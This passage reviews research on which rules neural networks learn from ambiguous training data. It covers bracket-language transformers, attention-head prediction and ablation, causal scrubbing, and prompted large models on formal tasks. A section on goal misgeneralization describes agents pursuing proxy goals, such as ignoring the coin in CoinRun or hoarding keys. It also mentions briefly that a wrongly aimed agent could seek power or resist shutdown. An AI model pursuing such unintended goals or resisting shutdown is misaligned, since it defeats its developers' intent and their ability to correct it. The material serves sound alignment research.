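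These failures left the transformer trained on shortest paths poor at handling detours. When 10% of its turns were replaced by the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, it produced a valid route only 6% of the time, down from 99%. The transformer trained on random walks still succeeded every time. Results were similar for the board game Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both tests and still performed well when some of its moves were replaced, while one trained on championship games did not. Varied routes and games visit more states in more ways, which probably gives a network less opportunity to succeed without tracking the state.

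Unlike L*, these tests need the intended automaton for comparison. They measure how far a network is from the intended rule but do not construct the rule it follows. The results also depend on which continuations count as allowed. For the taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed only if the network gave each of its symbols a probability above 1%.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

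Another approach is to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar strings by looking inside it while it processes familiar ones. Li and colleagues tried this on their 270 bracket networks.

The network gives its answer at the end of the string, so they looked at how much attention each head paid from that position to each bracket. A bracket is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening brackets. In `())(((`, only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on this string if a threshold separates the third bracket's attention weight from all the others. For example, a head would qualify if it gave the third bracket a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, or if it gave the third bracket the lowest weight.

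Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. They can check this on familiar strings, because strings with unequal counts often contain violations. Both rules reject these strings, so a network that only counts can reject them without tracking where the violations are. A head that tracks them is therefore a clue that the network also uses the order of the brackets.

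A hierarchical head was a fairly reliable sign that a network followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the distinguishing strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half of the strings had such a head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none followed the nesting rule.

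The researchers tested prediction on new networks by measuring how often a method ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting group above a randomly chosen network from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared the hierarchical head with the training settings alone and with a classifier that used five simpler attention statistics, such as the largest weight.

| Evidence used | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with an unfamiliar setting |
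|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, knowing them was more useful than looking inside the network. The networks compared in the last column all had the same depth and weight decay, so the settings were of little use for distinguishing them, but the attention head still helped to some extent. This is the better evidence that attention contains information about the learned rule beyond what the training settings provide.

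The 79 six-layer question-formation networks showed a similar but weaker signal. In at least 80% of familiar sentences, a head in one of the first three layers puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network produces the question. That auxiliary is also the first one in familiar sentences, so the pattern alone does not show whether the head helps the network choose the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary.

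Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those 59 favoured the structural rule. Networks with the head made up 85% of all those that favoured the rule, so about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, favoured it. Finding the head therefore raises the probability that a network favours the structural rule only from 67% to 76%. Not finding it is more informative, because it lowers that probability to about 40%.

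### What happens when the heads are disabled

A head can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. To test whether the bracket networks used their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues performed an ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the effect. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, then retested the networks on the distinguishing strings.

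The result depended on the type of head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always pay more attention to violations. Networks with these heads rejected fewer distinguishing strings after the ablation, as we would expect if the heads support the nesting rule.
- **Sign-matching heads** pay more attention to violations only if the string ends on one. Otherwise they favour the other brackets, as they do on every distinguishing string, since these all end with equal counts. Networks with these heads rejected more distinguishing strings after the ablation, so the heads seem to suppress the nesting rule.

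The researchers saw the same pattern whether they disabled one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average. Sign-matching heads were by far the more common type, and both types were associated with the nesting rule.

The evidence that a head can suppress the rule it predicts is less direct than it first appears, because Li and colleagues classified the heads differently for the ablations and the predictions. They used the heads' behaviour on the distinguishing strings for the ablation results above, and their behaviour on familiar strings for the predictions. When they used the familiar-string classification for the ablations as well, disabling either type of head tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the distinguishing strings, which may explain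 part of the difference.

Ablating a head lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often substantially changed the network's answers on the distinguishing strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so a head that is unimportant on familiar data may still be important on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for a disabled head on familiar strings but are less reliable elsewhere.

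In the question-formation networks, disabling the predictive heads changed the average score on the distinguishing sentences by less than one percentage point, and every network still scored perfectly on familiar sentences. In these networks, the heads predicted the rule without measurably supporting or suppressing it.

### Many attention patterns can solve the same task

Other work gives more reason to be careful with attention patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer can handle nested brackets of limited depth, in strings of any length, while spreading its attention equally over all earlier positions. A natural way to predict the next closing bracket is to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, as a program with a stack would, but the transformer doesn't need to do this.

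This works because a matched pair of brackets has no effect on which closing brackets are legal later, so its contributions can cancel out. If the first layer computes each bracket's type and depth, the second can give the two members of a pair opposite contributions. The sum then contains only the contributions of unmatched opening brackets, from which the network can identify the last one. Wen and colleagues call the general requirement the balance condition, and many different attention patterns satisfy it.

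Networks trained on the same task also varied widely in their attention patterns. Two-layer transformers with one head per layer were trained from 40 random starting points on brackets of two types, nested at most four deep. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on familiar strings, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. On one string, the summed squared difference between two networks' patterns averaged 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks had position encodings, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

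These results are compatible with the predictions from hierarchical heads. Wen and colleagues show that a network can do the task without an easily recognizable attention pattern. This could explain why about a third of the networks that leaned towards the nesting rule had no hierarchical head. The presence of such a head can still be informative.

They also do not show that attention is unimportant in any particular network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on other two-layer transformers with one head per layer. When the researchers blocked attention to the last unmatched opening bracket, performance collapsed, and restoring that attention was enough to recover it. Probes could easily read the depth of each bracket from the networks' internal vectors, but removing the depth information had almost no effect.

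### Explanations that fail on unfamiliar strings

Researchers often simplify a network's internal vectors before interpreting them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar strings. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, then simplified the second attention layer in three ways.

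One way of simplifying the network was to keep only the most important dimensions of the vectors that determine attention. With just four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Replacing similar vectors with a shared average had the same problem. Someone who studied only these simplified versions would underestimate how well the original network generalizes.

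The third simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original network well on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, which scored about 75%. Judging the network by this version would make it look more reliable on deeper nesting than it was. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code.

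An explanation can therefore match the network on all familiar inputs and still be wrong on exactly the strings that distinguish rival rules.

### Checking a hypothesized algorithm

A more demanding approach is to state a complete hypothesis about how a network works and test it part by part. Researchers did this for a three-layer transformer that classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They proposed that two of its attention heads checked whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal, and that a third checked whether the brackets ever went out of order.

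They tested the hypothesis with causal scrubbing, which runs a separate string through each part of the network. Each string is chosen to agree with the original only on the feature that the part supposedly computes. For example, a head that only checks for equal counts should work just as well if its input comes from any other string with equal counts. The score is 100% if the network's loss does not change and 0% if it becomes as bad as with randomly shuffled labels.

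The first version of the hypothesis scored 88%. The researchers suspected it was incomplete because one of the counting heads often pushed the answer toward "unbalanced" on strings such as `)(()`, which have equal counts but begin with a closing bracket. When they added a check that the first bracket opens, the score rose to 93%. In the other bracket experiment, 18 of the networks used this same cue on the distinguishing strings.

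The 88% score alone did not reveal the missing check, because equal counts and a correct first bracket usually go together in balanced strings. High scores can also be misleading because they don't reflect how confident the wrong answers are. A more detailed version of the hypothesis scored 72%, but its loss was worse than that of a model that gives every string the same probability, because the scrubbed network was often confidently wrong. The researchers ran these tests only on random strings, on which the original network was almost perfect, so the results do not show that the hypothesis holds for harder strings.

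### Prediction without a causal claim

Researchers commonly judge an explanation of a network by intervening on the parts it describes. By that standard, a hierarchical head that suppresses the nesting rule is a poor explanation of why the network follows that rule. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that intervention is not the only basis for explaining behaviour, because researchers can predict what a network will do on unfamiliar strings just by observing its attention patterns.

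Li and colleagues develop this argument with a comparison to genetics. Studies can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers, and the link is useful for prediction even if the mechanism is unknown. Similarly, an attention head may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. If it reliably appears in networks that learned the rule, an experimenter can use it as a sign that a network learned the rule without claiming that the head implements it.

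This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the heads are not causes, but it makes the evidence depend on the population of networks. Someone has to train many similar networks and test them on distinguishing strings to learn what the head indicates, so the correlation is unavailable for a single network with no similar networks to compare. The prediction also holds only as far as new networks resemble the old ones, and it was already weaker for bracket networks with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay.

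A correlation is also not enough to show how to change what a network does. Sign-matching heads are common in bracket networks that follow the nesting rule, but disabling one to stop a network from following the rule would probably make it follow the rule more closely, judging by the ablations on the distinguishing strings.

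## What these experiments say about goal misgeneralization

The bracket networks that follow the equal-count rule were trained only on correctly labeled examples, but they still learned a rule that nobody intended. Systems that act, such as game-playing agents, can fail in a similar way, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. How far the bracket results apply to that failure depends partly on what counts as a goal.

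### Three definitions

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. In a new environment, the agent may stop doing anything sensible, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for the second kind of failure.

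Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it produces. The first, p_agt(τ), is the average probability of that trajectory for agents that pursue various goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is its average probability for "devices", which respond to inputs by fixed rules without pursuing anything. An agent misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low but, on average:

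p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on scripted trajectories in a small grid. A trajectory that headed straight for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. One that wandered at random until it found a memorized path had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also criticizes the definition for not formally defining "low reward".

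Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions, all in the new setting:

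1. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model can show goal misgeneralization without representing a goal internally. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

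In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define more precisely what it means for two goals to fit the same training. Let U be the training objective and Ũ another way of scoring outcomes. Training is ambiguous between them if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. They diverge substantially if, in some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very poor for U. An agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for U in training, but in new distributions it is optimal for Ũ and very poor for U.

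They prove that if training is ambiguous in this way, and the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, it might produce one that misgeneralizes. This follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't establish how likely misgeneralization is. Real training methods are also much more likely to produce some solutions than others. For example, none of the 90 one-layer bracket networks learned the nesting rule.

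In all three definitions, the feedback during training is correct. If the reward is wrong, the problem is goal misspecification. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in the *International AI Safety Report* and illustrate goal misgeneralization with an agent that should have learned to collect a coin.

### The coin at the end of the level

In that experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin. It trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

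The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

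Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. After training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent could collect coins anywhere.

The original training levels also fit a third goal, reaching the wall behind the coin. To test whether the agent had learned this goal, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different proxies from the same reward.

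### Matching rules to goals

The bracket experiment and CoinRun correspond part by part:

| Formal language task | Reinforcement learning | Bracket example | CoinRun example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training strings | Ambiguous reward | Each string satisfies both rules or neither | Coin always at the right-hand end |
| Intended rule | Intended goal | Nesting | Get the coin |
| Rival rule | Proxy goal | Equal counts | Go right |
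| Distinguishing strings | Distinguishing environments | Equal counts, wrong order | Coin somewhere else |
| Consistent answers under the rival rule | Retained competence | Accepts all 1,000 strings | Gets past obstacles to the end |

The first four rows match closely. On every training string, the same answer scores best under both bracket rules, so the data are ambiguous as Friedl and colleagues define the term. The rules also diverge substantially, since a network that follows the equal-count rule perfectly gets every string that distinguishes the two rules wrong.

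The last row needs more care. In CoinRun, getting past obstacles serves both goals, so an observer can see the agent's skill separately from its goal. The corresponding skill for brackets is counting, which both rules require. The networks accept all 1,000 distinguishing strings, but so would a network that accepted everything. The stronger evidence that they still count is that they also reject nearly all strings with unequal counts. At length 20, about 39% of those strings are only one bracket away from having equal counts, so a network could hardly separate the two groups this well without counting.

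### Which results resemble goal misgeneralization

The networks that follow the equal-count rule are the closest match to goal misgeneralization. As in goal misgeneralization, they do worse than an incompetent system would. They score 0% on the distinguishing strings, where random guessing scores 50%. Similarly, the agent that followed the misleading partner did much worse than an agent acting at random.

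However, most of these networks may not meet the first condition that Shah and colleagues set. Of the 66 networks in which Li and colleagues found this behaviour on every distinguishing string, 61 had only one layer. If one layer is not enough to learn the nesting rule, those networks failed because they were not capable of the intended task. The other five had three layers. Depth cannot explain their failure, because some three-layer networks learned to reject nearly all the distinguishing strings.

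Question formation provides more direct evidence of capability. Ahuja and colleagues could bring out the structural rule by switching off some attention heads, even though the full network still mostly followed the linear rule.

Transformers that track parity well at the training length but fall to chance, about 50%, on longer strings resemble the agent with the upside-down view. No rival rule explains their answers. The occasional memory errors on flip-flop strings are also capability failures. Transformers that never fitted their parity training data belong to neither group, because they never learned the task.

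The many bracket networks that gave mixed answers are harder to classify, because each might follow some other coherent rule or follow the nesting rule unreliably.

### From rules to goals

The argument that these experiments bear on goals has five steps:

1. Correct feedback on a limited range of situations can fit more than one rule or goal.
2. When it does, inductive bias and chance determine which one a system learns.
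3. Systems sometimes learn an unintended one and follow it consistently where the two conflict.
4. Tests on familiar situations cannot reveal this.
5. The first four steps apply to agents and goals as well as to classifiers and rules.

If all five hold, correct feedback does not guarantee the intended goal.

The first step is a matter of logic, and the fourth follows from it because both rules give the same answers in every familiar situation. Formal language tasks contribute most to the second and third steps, because researchers can train hundreds of small networks on the same data and know exactly which rule each answer fits. Experiments such as CoinRun directly support the third step for agents.

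The fifth step is the most doubtful and draws the main objections. Even if those objections fail, the conclusion is only that unintended goals are possible, because researchers designed both the bracket data and the CoinRun levels to be ambiguous. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were constructed deliberately and so provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

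### Can a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only in terms of behaviour, so under their definition a bracket network's rule can be compared to a goal even though the network does not plan or want anything. They apply the definition to image classifiers, including one that learned to detect snow instead of wolves because all its training pictures of wolves contained snow.

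They also describe a flight-booking assistant with no neural network at all. It scores each flight using three weights, for price, stops and night travel, and searches for weights that reproduce a customer's past choices. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2:

| Flight | Price | Stops | Night? | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
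| Past choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the customer's choice the highest score. Now suppose the assistant must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 9. The customer's weights score the day flight −4 and the night flight −12, so the customer would prefer the day flight. The assistant's weights score them 4 and 11, so it books the night flight.

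This broad sense of "goal" risks being empty, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Shah and colleagues therefore look for a non-trivial task that the system performs almost perfectly. The equal-count rule qualifies, since one simple comparison predicts a network's answers to all 1,000 distinguishing strings.

Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers because they think capability failures are difficult to separate from goal failures in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function. Having an exact rule for brackets removes some of this difficulty, but the 61 one-layer networks show that some remains. Langosco and colleagues do agree that goal misgeneralization does not require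 a system that has learned to plan or search internally.

Formal language tasks can help show how training selects an unintended rule, but not how much harm follows. A network that learns the wrong rule for matching brackets can only give wrong answers to the strings it receives, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal could use its skills to seek power or prevent people from shutting it down. The tasks provide no evidence about whether an agent would do that.

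### Few rules, known in advance

In a bracket task, an experimenter can list a few plausible rules that the network might have learned instead of the intended one. But a system trained on real data might have learned any of a vast number of goals, and it might not have a coherent goal at all in unfamiliar situations.

Recent work suggests that small agents, at least, can be surprisingly coherent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two objects.

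Scores for each object, calculated separately for each agent from three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to persist after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. Similarly, networks that first trained on parity later used it when tracking permutations.

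Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape rather than colour. But in another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89% of 102 trials. Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard type for images, so a similar architecture does not guarantee the same preference. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence and used a single architecture.

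Small experiments can also turn up rival rules that nobody listed beforehand, such as the first-bracket rule. But the objection is right that they cannot show how often realistic training leaves a simple rival in place. Larger systems have more possible rivals, but their more varied training data also rule more of them out. Shah and colleagues propose measuring the frequency directly, by finding what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they change.

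### Labels and rewards

A label gives the correct answer, whereas a reward only scores what the agent did. Shah and colleagues treat both as ways of scoring a function on training data, so their argument applies to two functions with the same high score whether that score came from labels or rewards.

Friedl and colleagues describe a case with labels that are always correct. A model learns to judge whether code works, using labels from a human engineer on code that the engineer can assess reliably. It could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. They point out that their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

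This answers the part of the objection that concerns ambiguity, but reinforcement learning has sources of rival goals that bracket classification lacks. For example, an agent can learn to pursue a useful step as a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it needed only half of them. A classifier has no intermediate steps to pursue, because it gives one answer and receives its label immediately.

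An agent can also create unfamiliar situations through its own actions. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent gained points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could collect shields that destroyed the monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly as intended. A bracket network's answers have no effect on which strings it sees next, so formal language tasks isolate one cause of goal misgeneralization and leave out others.

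### Adding distinguishing examples

The most obvious remedy is to train on situations where the rules or goals conflict. Networks trained this way learned the structural rule in question formation, and in CoinRun, including such conflicts in just 2% of training levels made a large difference.

Training examples that distinguish the two rules may not be enough if they are very rare. If they made up 0.5% of the bracket strings, a network that followed the equal-count rule would still get 99.5% of its training answers right, which is above the 99% that all 270 networks reached on familiar strings. Further training would favour the nesting rule, but someone who stopped at 99% could end up with a network that followed either rule.

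Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. They scale the total reward on each level to between 0 and 1. If a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average can therefore accept this agent if α is no greater than ε. If a share β of the deployment levels is distinguishing, and the agent loses more than C on each, its average loss there is more than βC. With α at 0.5%, β at 100% and C at 0.8, an agent that loses at most 0.5% of the maximum reward in training loses more than 80% of it in deployment.

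### Training on high-regret situations

Their remedy is to find the rare levels and train on them more often. They use regret, which for a given level is:

regret = (best possible expected reward) − (the agent's expected reward)

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the agent's worst-case regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is more useful than low reward for selecting levels, because a level that no agent can solve produces low reward but no regret. If the agent ignores the true goal, its regret is high on levels where pursuing that goal requires different behavior, so it trains on more of them.

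Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because some policy is optimal on every level at once, which makes the smallest achievable worst-case regret zero. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it assumes the adversary always finds the worst ones.

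They compared real training methods in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
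| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

One regret-based method kept a store of high-regret levels and replayed them. A more flexible one also made small random changes to stored levels. In the corner game, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough for every regret-based method. When the flexible method could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it was highly robust in all three games at every share above zero.

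The methods are less reliable when they have to estimate regret. The practical estimate used the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level. In the keys and chests game, agents rarely happened to earn a high reward on distinguishing levels, so the regret estimates were too low. The flexible method did worse than ordinary training in that game.

Regret would be easy to calculate for brackets, since it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An adversary could create distinguishing strings by changing `()` to `)(` somewhere in a nested string, then add the ones the network got wrong to the training data.

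### When the rival never shows up in training

Both remedies depend on situations in which the rival rule or goal leads to different behaviour from the intended one. The replay method can only replay levels it has already drawn, so it cannot help if none of them distinguish the two. The flexible method could still succeed without such levels at the start, but only if its random changes could create them.

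Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that designers can reward the right behaviour in these situations once they find them. This may fail in the code example, because the distinguishing cases are those with flaws the engineer cannot see, so adding them to the training data would add wrong labels. Designers may also not think of the relevant situations. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before a pandemic, which learns to book restaurants because its user has always met friends there.

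There is a partial exception for brackets. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed which rule networks learned by reweighting ambiguous strings. Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when many small changes to a network's weights leave its loss almost unchanged. If rules A and B fit the data equally well, then for an idealized Bayesian learner with n training examples:

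log(odds of A over B) ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) · log n

With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in λ gives odds of about 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affected λ for the two rules. The strings whose effects differed most between the rules were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining with a different mix of strings changed the proportion of networks that followed each rule, and this could happen without the rival rule giving a wrong answer on any training string. But the experimenters had to know both rules, and the method assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the idealized learner.

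When the rival rule is unknown, Shah and colleagues suggest training several models and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This would have caught many errors in the bracket networks, because those trained with different seeds often disagreed on the distinguishing strings. But all 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned the equal-count rule, so a group of them would have agreed on the wrong answer almost every time.

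## How large pretrained models do on the same tasks

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task from random starting weights. A large language model has already trained on a huge amount of text, and experimenters usually give it a formal task in a prompt, without changing its weights. Altabaa and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same tasks. The large models failed several tasks that small trained transformers solve when they had to answer immediately, but GPT-5 solved most of them when it could first work through a problem step by step.

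Most of the models tested below came out in 2024 or 2025, and the newest came out in March 2026. Their failures are weak evidence about what later models can do.

### Trained and prompted models side by side

The five large models were GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 (both 2025). Each prompt described a task in words, gave three solved examples of size 12 and posed one new problem of size 8 to 128. Size usually means the number of bits or symbols. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, a task counted as solved if at least one model scored 90% or more at size 128, on a scale where chance is 0%. The small transformers were trained and tested at the same size, and at least one had to reach that score at size 256.

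| Small trained transformers | Prompted models, no reasoning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | Checking whether all bits are 1 |
| Solved | Failed | Majority; finding the symbol at a given position; brackets with limited depth (one or two types); one-step induction |
| Failed | Solved | Checking whether a graph contains a given connection |
| Failed | Failed | Parity; binary addition; combining the bits at two or three given positions; brackets with unlimited depth; longer induction; finding a path through a graph |

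The prompted models had some success on the majority task with short strings but not with long ones. Nearly half of all 128-bit strings have between 61 and 67 ones, so a rough estimate of which symbol is more common is often wrong.

Small transformers can learn majority and position lookup, so neither task is beyond the architecture. But lookup was easier for them in one way, because they received each position as a single dedicated symbol and had thousands of examples from which to learn which place it stood for. The prompted models received an ordinary number and had to find the right item in a list. The prompt also numbered positions from 0, so a model that counted from 1 would return the neighbouring symbol. That symbol matches the correct one only one time in eight, so the model's score would look like guessing.

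By contrast, the pretrained models could do the graph task without the extra feedback that small transformers needed. This may be because finding an earlier mention of the same two names also helps in predicting ordinary text.

None of the seven theories of transformers predicted these outcomes well. C-RASP did best, with 12 of 17 tasks right, but predicting that the prompted models would fail every task would have got 15 right. The large models differ from the small ones in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Altabaa and colleagues cite *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) as a study of how pretraining itself affects retrieval and copying.

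### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning set to medium effort. It solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1.

The model and the prompts stayed the same, so the reasoning caused the improvement. It serves the same purpose as the scratchpads that helped small networks. The seven theories cover only a single pass through a transformer's layers, so GPT-5's success with reasoning doesn't contradict them.

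Altabaa and colleagues think that the answer format probably caused the failures on brackets. The prompt contained a balanced string, and the model had to list, for every prefix, all the symbols that could legally come next. A string of 128 bracket pairs requires 257 such lists, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a model got each list right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would give a fully correct answer for only 8% of such strings. They chose this format to avoid designing hard negative examples.

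The models' individual answers could be more informative than their all-or-nothing scores. With one type of bracket, the nesting rule forbids a closing bracket after `()`, but the equal-count rule allows it because a later opening bracket could restore the balance. A model that followed the equal-count rule would therefore make a recognizable mistake after every balanced prefix, but it would get the same score as a model that made one mistake near the end.

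In the addition task, GPT-5 ran out of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) before finishing 3% to 25% of its answers, depending on the format. The researchers marked these answers wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some intermediate sizes, but would not have changed the conclusion at size 128.

### Random automata and n-gram predictors

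Those prompts state the rule, so they test whether a model can carry it out. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tested whether models can work out a rule from examples. They generated random automata with three states and three symbols, which makes it unlikely that a model already knows the particular language, and set two tasks:

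- **Completion:** the model sees 30 strings of length 10 that the automaton accepts, then a new beginning of five symbols. It must add one to five symbols so that the automaton accepts the result.
- **Next output:** the model sees 30 symbols, each of the first 29 followed by a 1 if the automaton would accept the string so far and a 0 if not. It must predict the last output.

One study compared 25 language models with n-gram predictors. An n-gram predictor takes the last n − 1 symbols, finds earlier places where the same sequence occurred, and predicts the symbol that most often followed. If there is no match, it uses one symbol fewer. Suppose each output shows whether the number of a's so far is even. A 3-gram predictor uses the previous output and the current symbol, which is enough because an a always reverses the output and other symbols leave it unchanged. If a task has three states but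 only two possible outputs, two states must share an output, so the previous output doesn't always reveal the state.

| Predictor | Completion | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among all three-state automata that fit the examples | 100% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 4-gram | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| 3-gram | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Best language model | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 88.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
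| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Random string, or always the same output | 53.3% | 68.9% |

Every language model did worse than the 4-gram on both tasks. The near-perfect scores in the first row show that the examples contained enough information, so ambiguity does not explain the gap. The architecture does not explain it either. Gupta and colleagues cite Akyürek and colleagues (2024), who found that transformers trained specifically to infer automata from examples did so better than n-grams.

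The prompts behind these scores did not mention automata. When Gupta and colleagues told GPT-5 that a three-state automaton had produced the outputs, its score on the second task rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, level with the vote among all automata. GPT-5 could evidently do the inference once the prompt specified the kind of rule. On the completion task, it scored only 66.0% with the same information, but 87.5% when the researchers instead described an equivalent problem about a house with three rooms connected by portals. These figures are imprecise because they tested GPT-5 on only 30 automata, but a difference of more than 20 points between two descriptions of the same problem makes any single score hard to interpret.

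The number of examples matters too. As the researchers lengthened the sequence in the second task from 30 symbols to 600, Mistral NeMo Minitron, an 8-billion-parameter model, overtook the 5-gram and roughly matched the 6-gram. On the completion task, it stayed below the 4-gram even with 600 example strings.

### Writing down an automaton

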